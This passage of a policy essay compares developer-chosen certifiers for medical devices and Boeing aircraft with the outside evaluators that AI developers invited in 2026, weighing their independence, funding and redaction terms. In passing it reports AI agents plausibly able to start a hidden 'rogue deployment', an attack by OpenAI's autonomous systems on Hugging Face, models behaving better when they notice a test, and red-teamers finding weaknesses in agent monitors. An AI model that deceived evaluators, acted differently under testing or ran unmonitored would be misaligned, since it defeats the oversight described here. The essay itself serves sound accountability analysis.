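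The EU had to extend the deadline for recertifying older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission which found that more than half of device companies have cut their product ranges because of the new rules. This is a drawback of the stricter rules, because a patient whose device is taken off the market may be worse off than one whose device was inspected leniently.

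The shortage may have made certifiers more independent of their clients. A manufacturer that sacks a strict notified body now has to wait a year or more for another, so its threat to leave is less credible. But governments also have less credible threats to withdraw a large notified body's approval, because doing so would leave thousands of devices in need of a new certifier.

Medical device certifiers had refused only 650 of 28,489 applications, or 2.3 per cent, up to February 2025, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. About two-thirds of the refusals were for incomplete applications or for products the certifier had no approval to certify. The refusal rate is a poor guide to how strict certifiers are, because they can send questions back until the manufacturer fixes the problem or gives up. Nobody seems to have repeated a sample of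 their assessments, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen parts of the regulation. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews based on risk. Assessments would have deadlines. Regular audits could take place every two years instead of every year where justified, according to Casus Consulting's *MDR IVDR reform proposal COM(2025)1023*. The proposal was before the European Parliament in March 2026.

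Fewer audits would give a manufacturer like PIP more time between checks, and deadlines might push a certifier to approve a doubtful file. But the European Parliament's summary also mentions extra resources for overseeing the notified bodies, which could make up for some of the lost audits if officials use them to recheck certifiers' work. Manufacturers would still choose their certifiers under the main changes.

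### Why the FAA lets manufacturers certify aircraft

Nobody can sell a new aircraft design in the United States until the FAA has certified that it meets hundreds of detailed rules. The FAA has delegated some of this work to companies since 1956. It argues that it has too few engineers to check everything, and that a manufacturer's engineers know the product far better than any official could. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

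American flying became very safe under this system. Only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018, when airlines flew more than ten million flights a year. Engines, training and air traffic control also improved, so this record does not prove that delegation made flying safer. But it would have been hard to argue in 2018 that delegation was making flying dangerous, and a joint report by government and industry had recommended in 2012 that the FAA delegate more.

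For decades the FAA individually appointed the engineers who did the certification work, and they reported to a contact at the agency. Many were employees of the manufacturer. Some companies had authority to certify as organisations, but the FAA still approved each person they appointed.

In 2005 the FAA created a single programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), for companies to which it delegated certification work, and by November 2009 all of them had moved to it. Once the FAA had approved a company's selection process and about two years had passed, the company could now choose its own representatives without asking the FAA about each one. The agency said that managing one organisation was more efficient than managing many individuals.

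| Period | Who selected the representatives | Who paid them | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ODA programme | The FAA | The manufacturer or another client | The FAA, though their employer could also dismiss them |
| From 2009, after the first two years | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer or the FAA |
| Since 2022 | The manufacturer proposes and the FAA approves each one | The manufacturer | The manufacturer or the FAA |

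The change of 2005 to 2009 is useful because it let the company select the representatives while leaving payment arrangements roughly the same. But nobody measured how accurate the representatives' decisions were before and after.

The Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, soon found problems with the new arrangement. The inspector general's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011) describes a representative who ignored part of the fuel system rules in declaring that an aircraft complied with them. FAA engineers wanted the manufacturer to remove him. The company argued for nearly a year before suspending him, and he kept approving data in the FAA's name during that time. The same company promoted another engineer to a management post in its certification unit, although the FAA had recorded that he lacked integrity and should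 never represent the agency again.

These cases show that the company and the FAA could want quite different people for the job, but they come from one of the three manufacturers the auditors visited, so we can't tell from them how common such appointments were. FAA managers were not always stricter than the company. When the manufacturer asked for the FAA's view on a senior appointment, the managers approved the candidate their own engineers had objected to most.

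### The representatives at Boeing

Boeing had about 1,500 representatives when it developed the 737 MAX airliner. About 45 FAA employees oversaw them, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 62 representatives. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

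Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty readings from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the fullest account of the representatives' part in this.

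The representatives knew of two important findings about MCAS, but nobody passed either to the FAA. In 2016, after a Boeing test pilot struggled with repeated MCAS activation, one representative asked whether pilots could cope with it. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Several representatives also knew that another test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond much faster.

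In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it a "new function" would mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2017 another representative knew that a warning light for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the new aircraft, but did not tell the FAA.

Unlike TÜV at PIP, Boeing's representatives knew the product, saw the test results and did not have to announce their visits. This access helped several of them find the danger. They raised it with colleagues, who explained it away. No rule required the representatives to report it to the FAA, and the information did not reach anyone outside the company who could act on it.

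The ODA programme had made this harder. Under the old system, the FAA's own appointees talked regularly to a contact at the agency. At Boeing, managers and advisers now stood between most representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions the engineers received. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that before the change "we knew we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity" of the FAA's decisions, and thought this check no longer existed.

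The FAA was partly responsible for the failure. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft without telling the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's representatives. FAA test pilots in another office knew of the change but did not pass it on. The committee also found that senior FAA managers twice overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. Evidently, government inspectors could be captured too, even though Boeing neither chose nor paid them.

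### How many felt pressure

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who answered, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and four-fifths of that group had perceived it more than once. Twenty-nine per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

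If about 1,500 people received the survey, roughly a third replied. Those under pressure may have been more eager to reply, or more afraid to. The question also covered more than orders to approve something unsafe, and respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both Boeing's expert on a system and the FAA's representative for it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision. But even if nobody who failed to reply had felt pressure, about 200 of the 1,500 had, which is a lot for people who were supposed to act as the regulator.

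Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. However, 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting it, which makes the first figure less reassuring.

In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and the survey followed two notorious crashes, so the figure may be too high for the staff as a whole.

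An employee in this position has more to lose than an outside auditor. TÜV could have survived losing PIP as a client, but a Boeing representative who angered the company risked their salary and career. The FAA seldom removed representatives, and in one earlier case it took more than three years to remove an engineer whose work it distrusted.

### The 2020 Act

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since January 2022, a company that designs aircraft or their engines can propose new representatives, whom the Act calls "unit members", but cannot appoint them. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must approve or reject each one within 30 days and cannot hand this decision back to the company. The FAA may withdraw its approval at any time. The Act also told the FAA to review the qualifications of representatives already working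 for makers of large airliners.

The FAA regained its veto over who is selected, but the manufacturer still proposes the candidates. The required qualifications cover technical knowledge, good character and any recent serious violations. These tests should prevent the kind of promotion the inspector general criticised in 2011, but they are less likely to exclude a competent, honest engineer whom the company likes because he rarely argues.

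The Act also made it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large aircraft to interfere with a representative's work, and the FAA can fine the supervisor personally. The U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as harassment or threats, or as other duties that conflict with the certification work. The clause on conflicting duties addresses one of the main complaints in Boeing's survey, the representatives' dual role. The "blatant or egregious" standard seems to leave out ordinary schedule pressure or a disappointing, unexplained pay rise.

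A representative must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends its findings to the FAA. This spares the agency from sorting through minor disputes, but an employee who fears the company has to start by complaining to it. Representatives also have another channel, because the Act requires the FAA to appoint safety advisers to talk to them throughout a certification, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*.

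### Boeing under the new rules

The FAA had already begun penalizing Boeing for undue pressure. In early 2021 the company agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle two cases that both involved such allegations, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. It paid another $5.4 million for missing the targets of an earlier settlement. These sums were tiny for a company that made more than $80 billion in gross profit between 2010 and 2015.

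That February the inspector general warned that the ODA programme still did not prevent representatives from having conflicting duties, and that interference "remains a concern", as AIN (2021) reported. Two of the auditors' 14 recommendations were still open in 2026, but neither concerned pressure on representatives.

An expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit, leaving managers with fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. The FAA now had a say in who became a representative, but managers could still interfere or retaliate through representatives' pay and the rankings that decide whom Boeing lays off first.

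The FAA was also slow to use its new powers. In October 2024 the inspector general found that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed its decisions on allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported. FAA managers began the process of widening the unit's authority without knowing that some of these investigations were still open, according to Gilbert (2024, *DOT IG*). The FAA accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations.

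In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations in 2023 and 2024. It said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not comply. The incident happened almost two years after the Act's approval rule took effect, so the rule had not ended such pressure. But the case came to light and the FAA acted on it, which had rarely happened when Boeing was developing the MAX.

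The law requires the FAA to brief Congress twice a year until September 2028 on how the approvals are working, including its reasons for any rejections. The number of rejections would help show whether approval is more than a formality, but the FAA does not seem to have published it.

Two weeks after proposing the fine, the FAA gave Boeing back some of the authority it had taken away after the crashes and later production faults. Boeing's representatives could again issue the final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAXs and 787s, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The FAA could compare the faults each group recorded to test whether employees are more lenient than officials, but the test would be imperfect because everyone in the factory would know whose week it was.

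## AI evaluators invited and paid by developers in 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator may have much of the access that Boeing's representatives have at Boeing, but works for an outside organisation. By December Anthropic had brought in Accenture, a large consulting firm, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI had made agreements with METR and three other organisations.

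The developers chose all of these evaluators, much as landowners chose enclosure commissioners, but did not pay every evaluator. They kept considerable control over what the evaluators could see and publish.

### What an outside evaluator does

An evaluator usually sets a model a series of tasks and records what it does. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. For GPT-5, these groups looked at whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive the people overseeing it, plan laboratory experiments or help with cyberattacks.

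An evaluation's result depends on the test set-up as well as the model. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed if the tester gives it better tools and more time, so two honest evaluators can disagree about what the same model can do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state in their reports what claim the test was meant to support.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it. It also argues that such testing is too narrow, because the danger depends partly on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A model that notices a test may also behave better than it otherwise would.

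Apollo, which tests models for deception, had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But it had a good example in the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

### The pledges and the Forum's letter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trained them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei names METR as an example and compares the plan to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed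 to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems just after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field.

Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that while giving them far less access than an employee has. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,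 takes this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from that stronger pledge.

More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations tried to pin down what such promises should mean. They signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. Its main conditions are these:

- The developer should not own or govern the evaluator, or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.
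- Each developer should embed several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, and should be able to speak directly to the board.
- Evaluators should control their own reports. The developer may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
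- The developer should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.

The letter would still let the developer choose its evaluator. Its rules on ownership and other business exclude some candidates, as Parliament did in 1801 when it barred the lord's bailiff from serving as a commissioner. But a developer could pick the most sympathetic remaining candidate.

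Several signatories worked for evaluators that were about to make agreements with developers. They included the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and a member of METR's policy staff. All signed in a personal capacity. Their employers later accepted terms that fell short of what the letter asked for, which suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power. If an evaluator refuses poor terms, the developer may deny it access and can invite another.

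### Accenture as evaluator and customer

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the Forum published its letter. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's staff to attack its newest models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as Anthropic intends.

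The two companies already did a great deal of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its model, Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use the programming tool Claude Code, in what Amodei called Anthropic's "largest ever deployment". The companies also planned to sell a joint product to other businesses, develop services for banks, hospitals and governments, and invest together in a centre for designing new services.

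Accenture fails the Forum's test on other commercial business. Being a customer may not be its most serious conflict of interest, since customers have their own reasons to want a safe product. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude. If its evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous, they would hurt their colleagues' business.

Accenture could survive a quarrel with Anthropic. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, and Accenture's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $70 billion. But Arthur Andersen could also have survived losing Enron, and its Houston partners still depended on the account. In the same way, Accenture staff whose careers depend on the Claude business could put pressure on the firm's evaluators, unless it keeps the two groups well apart.

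Anthropic said in the same announcement that money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. That is a fair reason for paying an evaluator, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose a major business partner. It could have paid a firm it had no other dealings with, although few such firms could supply as many people as Accenture.

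A month later Anthropic published its own criteria for evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets these criteria depends on how strictly Anthropic interprets them. Accenture has tens of thousands of developers using Claude Code, so a dispute with Anthropic would be disruptive, though Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic for its survival.

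### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the Forum's conditions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

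METR says on its website that donations fund its work and that it has never accepted money from AI companies, though they give it a large amount of free access to their models.

Anthropic can still redact METR's reports. It could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. The Forum's letter would allow redaction only to protect a short list of interests.

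Anthropic's remaining power over METR is to end the arrangement. Gyges argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and that its staff know they could lose their access if they were difficult. An enclosure commissioner was more secure once Parliament had named him in an Act. Expelling METR a few months after a public pledge would do Anthropic some harm, because people would ask what METR had found. Anthropic could more easily give METR less to do, or let the arrangement lapse and invite someone else.

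### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI gave each evaluator a subject to assess. Using four evaluators meets one of the Forum's conditions, and Mowshowitz considers them good choices.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

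OpenAI also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends. It may screen them for security risks, breaches of confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible grounds. But this is the reverse of the procedure Congress introduced for aircraft in 2020, in which the regulator approves the manufacturer's representatives. A developer that can reject individuals may be able to avoid a critical reviewer without dismissing the organisation, as Enron did when it complained about Carl Bass.

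| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR's donors | Transluce, though OpenAI covers the computing costs |
| How the developer could end it | Stop funding the work | Withdraw access | Decline another assessment after six weeks |
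| Access | Tests of the newest models and their safeguards | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A few models and selected records, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Publication | No industry standard for what it must report | METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact | Transluce publishes, with redactions and nothing on unreleased models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details. OpenAI pays no fee, but the unsettled plan gives it some influence over the pilot, because Transluce has to finish the first six weeks on good enough terms to be invited back.

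The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious limit, since such models were one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, and can take complaints there directly. This meets the Forum's condition on access to the board, but how much it helps depends on the directors, since Enron's audit committee also had a warning from the auditor and did nothing.

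### What employees may tell Apollo

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable.

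The rules about employees are tighter. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has also listed the employees who may talk to Apollo. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation.

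Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If she is not on the list, the researcher has to stop and inform OpenAI. If she is on the list, Apollo can look for records that show the test never took place, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If Apollo finds no such records and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo cannot publish what she said. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

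OpenAI has some reason to want a rule like this, because an employee's casual remark may be wrong and a published report would make it look established. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But requiring the company's involvement will deter the employees who have most to fear from the company. Several of Boeing's representatives told only their colleagues about the dangers they had found. An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell someone beyond their colleagues would need a way to reach Apollo without the company knowing.

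Employees may already be nervous. In an October opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), a campaigner who helps whistleblowers in AI, argued that OpenAI's latest firings showed the risks of letting the industry police itself.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An outsider who can read them can learn what worries staff without asking anyone to take a risk. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work there, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These descriptions can both be accurate, because a team may have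 excellent access to a model but very little access to the people who built it.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in older industries. The Forum's letter allows payment if the fee does not depend on the findings.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers one training run, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. METR can decide what to investigate within that run and will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. The two have also agreed in principle on a later assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

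Goodfire differs from the other evaluators. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners may hope for another such offer, and an embarrassing report could make one less likely.

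### METR's ties to the companies

Gyges's case against METR, published days after Amodei's pledge, rests partly on its staff's personal connections. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such connections would have to withdraw. An accountant, for instance, could not normally audit someone they had lived with or dated.

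There are financial links too. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, Gyges writes, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Under an earlier name, Coefficient Giving funded the research centre that METR split off from in 2023. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

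METR says it cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. This rule is stricter than some evaluators' rules, but it does not address Gyges's complaint, which is about investors whose money arrives through a foundation. A better answer to the complaint is that METR has many other donors. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to an August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*. Even if that total includes the RAND grant, the grant is only about a seventh of it.

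Gyges also objects to METR's free use of AI models, which could cost METR millions of dollars to buy. Some of this use is unavoidable, because nobody can test a model without running it. But METR also uses the models for research and engineering, so if a company ended the free access, METR would have to pay to continue that work with them.

Access is probably worth more to METR than the money or the free use of models. From October 2025 to November 2026, METR published eight reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and safeguards. Without access, it could not have done most of this work, and donors would presumably have less reason to support it. The busiest enclosure commissioners likewise depended on landowners for their next appointment.

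None of this shows that METR has softened a report, and that would be difficult to show because METR's sympathies may long predate Anthropic's invitation. Many people in AI safety know each other, share offices and have worked for the same few organisations. Developers who want an expert in this subject will often choose a friend, or a friend's colleague, without meaning to. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That seems right about METR's authority, since it cannot order Anthropic to do anything, but too sweeping about its reports, several of which were probably unwelcome to Anthropic.

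Gyges's point about numbers is harder to answer. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR now has six people inside Anthropic and has also taken on work at OpenAI.

Transluce has closer financial ties to developers' staff than METR does. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees. These were unconditional personal donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models.

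Almost a third of Transluce's income came from people who work for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. This could bias Transluce in Anthropic's favor if it were assessing Anthropic. In its work on OpenAI, the bias could be against the company, because a harsh report might please those donors. Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, and it promises to disclose such funding alongside its results.

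### Reports the developers might not have wanted

The best evidence in the evaluators' favour is that they have published findings unflattering to developers. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and examine confidential information about how the companies used them. The main result, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

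METR has also tried to defeat the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and found more weaknesses. METR published accounts of both exercises.

Anthropic's August risk report considered whether its models could automate AI research to a dangerous degree. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold it had set as an early warning, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. According to NPR, METR's companion report on the speed of Anthropic's research worried people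 in the field because it raised the question of how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

An evaluator can embarrass a developer and still get invited back, which is better than the simplest theory of capture would predict. Anthropic admitted six METR staff five months after the report on rogue deployments, and OpenAI signed with METR less than a month after METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

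Still, METR has so far been honest when it had fairly little to lose. In the November review it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, and the models were almost four months old. A harder test would be to report, shortly before a launch, that the new model was too dangerous to release. The developer could lose a great deal of money, and METR might lose its access. The commissioners at South Cave were similarly considerate towards small owners when the large ones had little to lose by it.

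The published reports may also be a favourable sample, because readers do not see the assessments that a developer refused to allow or the questions that an evaluator decided not to raise. The terms that let Transluce list its refused requests should help with the first problem, but a contract can do little about the second.

### The dispute over redaction

Readers could see the main conclusions of METR's November report on Anthropic's research, but METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed.

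METR's earlier report on the four companies was much less redacted. METR had written a private report for each company, which could then decide what confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later report may have been more heavily redacted because it covered the speed of a company's research, which is an unusually valuable secret. If so, evaluators with deeper access will often learn more but be able to publish less of the evidence for what they learn.

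Redaction can distort a report even if the developer acts in good faith. For example, an evaluator might find ten important pieces of evidence about how fast a company's AI is improving, six alarming and four reassuring. The company removes five that would help its competitors. Details of a method that works very well are both the most useful evidence to a competitor and the most alarming, so all five may come from the alarming group. In that case, the public sees four reassuring facts and one alarming one.

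The right to disclose redactions is a partial remedy. In this example, the evaluator can say that half its best evidence was redacted and that its conclusion is more pessimistic than the remaining evidence would suggest. Readers then know not to judge by the remaining evidence alone, but they have to trust the evaluator's conclusion because they cannot check it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this kind of trust is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that developers rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. If experts are still working out what counts as evidence, they need to see the evidence and argue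 about it, because hiring more auditors to give confidential opinions would not produce a standard.

Anthropic answers that it cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to examine the confidential material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Secrecy is clearly right for instructions on making a weapon. The argument for it is weaker where publication would harm only Anthropic's lead over its rivals, because Anthropic then benefits from the secrecy and also decides how much it needs.

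When Anthropic published a report in early 2026 on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, it gave METR the unredacted version, which let an outsider review the redactions. METR (2026) judged them against four criteria, including their scope, and told readers where its own conclusions relied on confidential evidence. This works for a developer's own report, but when the developer redacts METR's report, METR can object and no neutral body decides who is right. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce at least sends such disputes to a committee of directors.

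It would also help if someone else could repeat the work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. A second evaluator could repeat a test on the same version of a model, like a back-check in Gujarat, but only if the developer kept that version and gave the evaluator access to it.

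### Testers who work for governments

Governments also employ evaluators. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which hires its staff and pays them out of taxes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could replace them with friendlier testers or stop their salaries. The institute resembles the central board that Parliament created for enclosure in 1845, except that the board could block a scheme.

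The institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both relied on developers' consent to test models before release. The American center signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. A developer that disliked a government report could therefore share its next model later or share less of it. Refusing a government outright would be riskier than ending a contract with a nonprofit, because a government can respond with legislation.

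Officials may have their own reasons to be lenient. In 2025 the same British department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services and attracting investment. A minister who wants a company to build data centres in Britain may not welcome an official report that its latest model is unsafe. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, even though they worked for the government and not for Boeing.

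Private and government evaluators are also not fully separate. The AI Security Institute both partners with METR and donates to it, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees advanced AI for the European Union. This money makes METR less dependent on donors with ties to the industry, but if the institute were to check METR's work, it would be judging an organisation it helps to fund.

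Government testers could be most useful for giving a second opinion on models that a developer's chosen evaluator has already examined. American inspectors did something similar at the PIP implant factory, and they did not need PIP's invitation. The AI Security Institute, however, generally cannot test an unreleased model until the developer hands it over.

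## Laws and proposals on who appoints AI auditors

In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law that makes the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year. California and Connecticut set up schemes to approve or register auditors, and members of Congress proposed federal licences for them. Most of these rules concern the auditor's skills and finances. The developer still seems to choose the auditor in all three states.

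In some circumstances, the European Commission can appoint its own experts to examine a model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general change, in which developers would pay into a compulsory fund whose administrator would assign their evaluators.

### The Illinois audit rule

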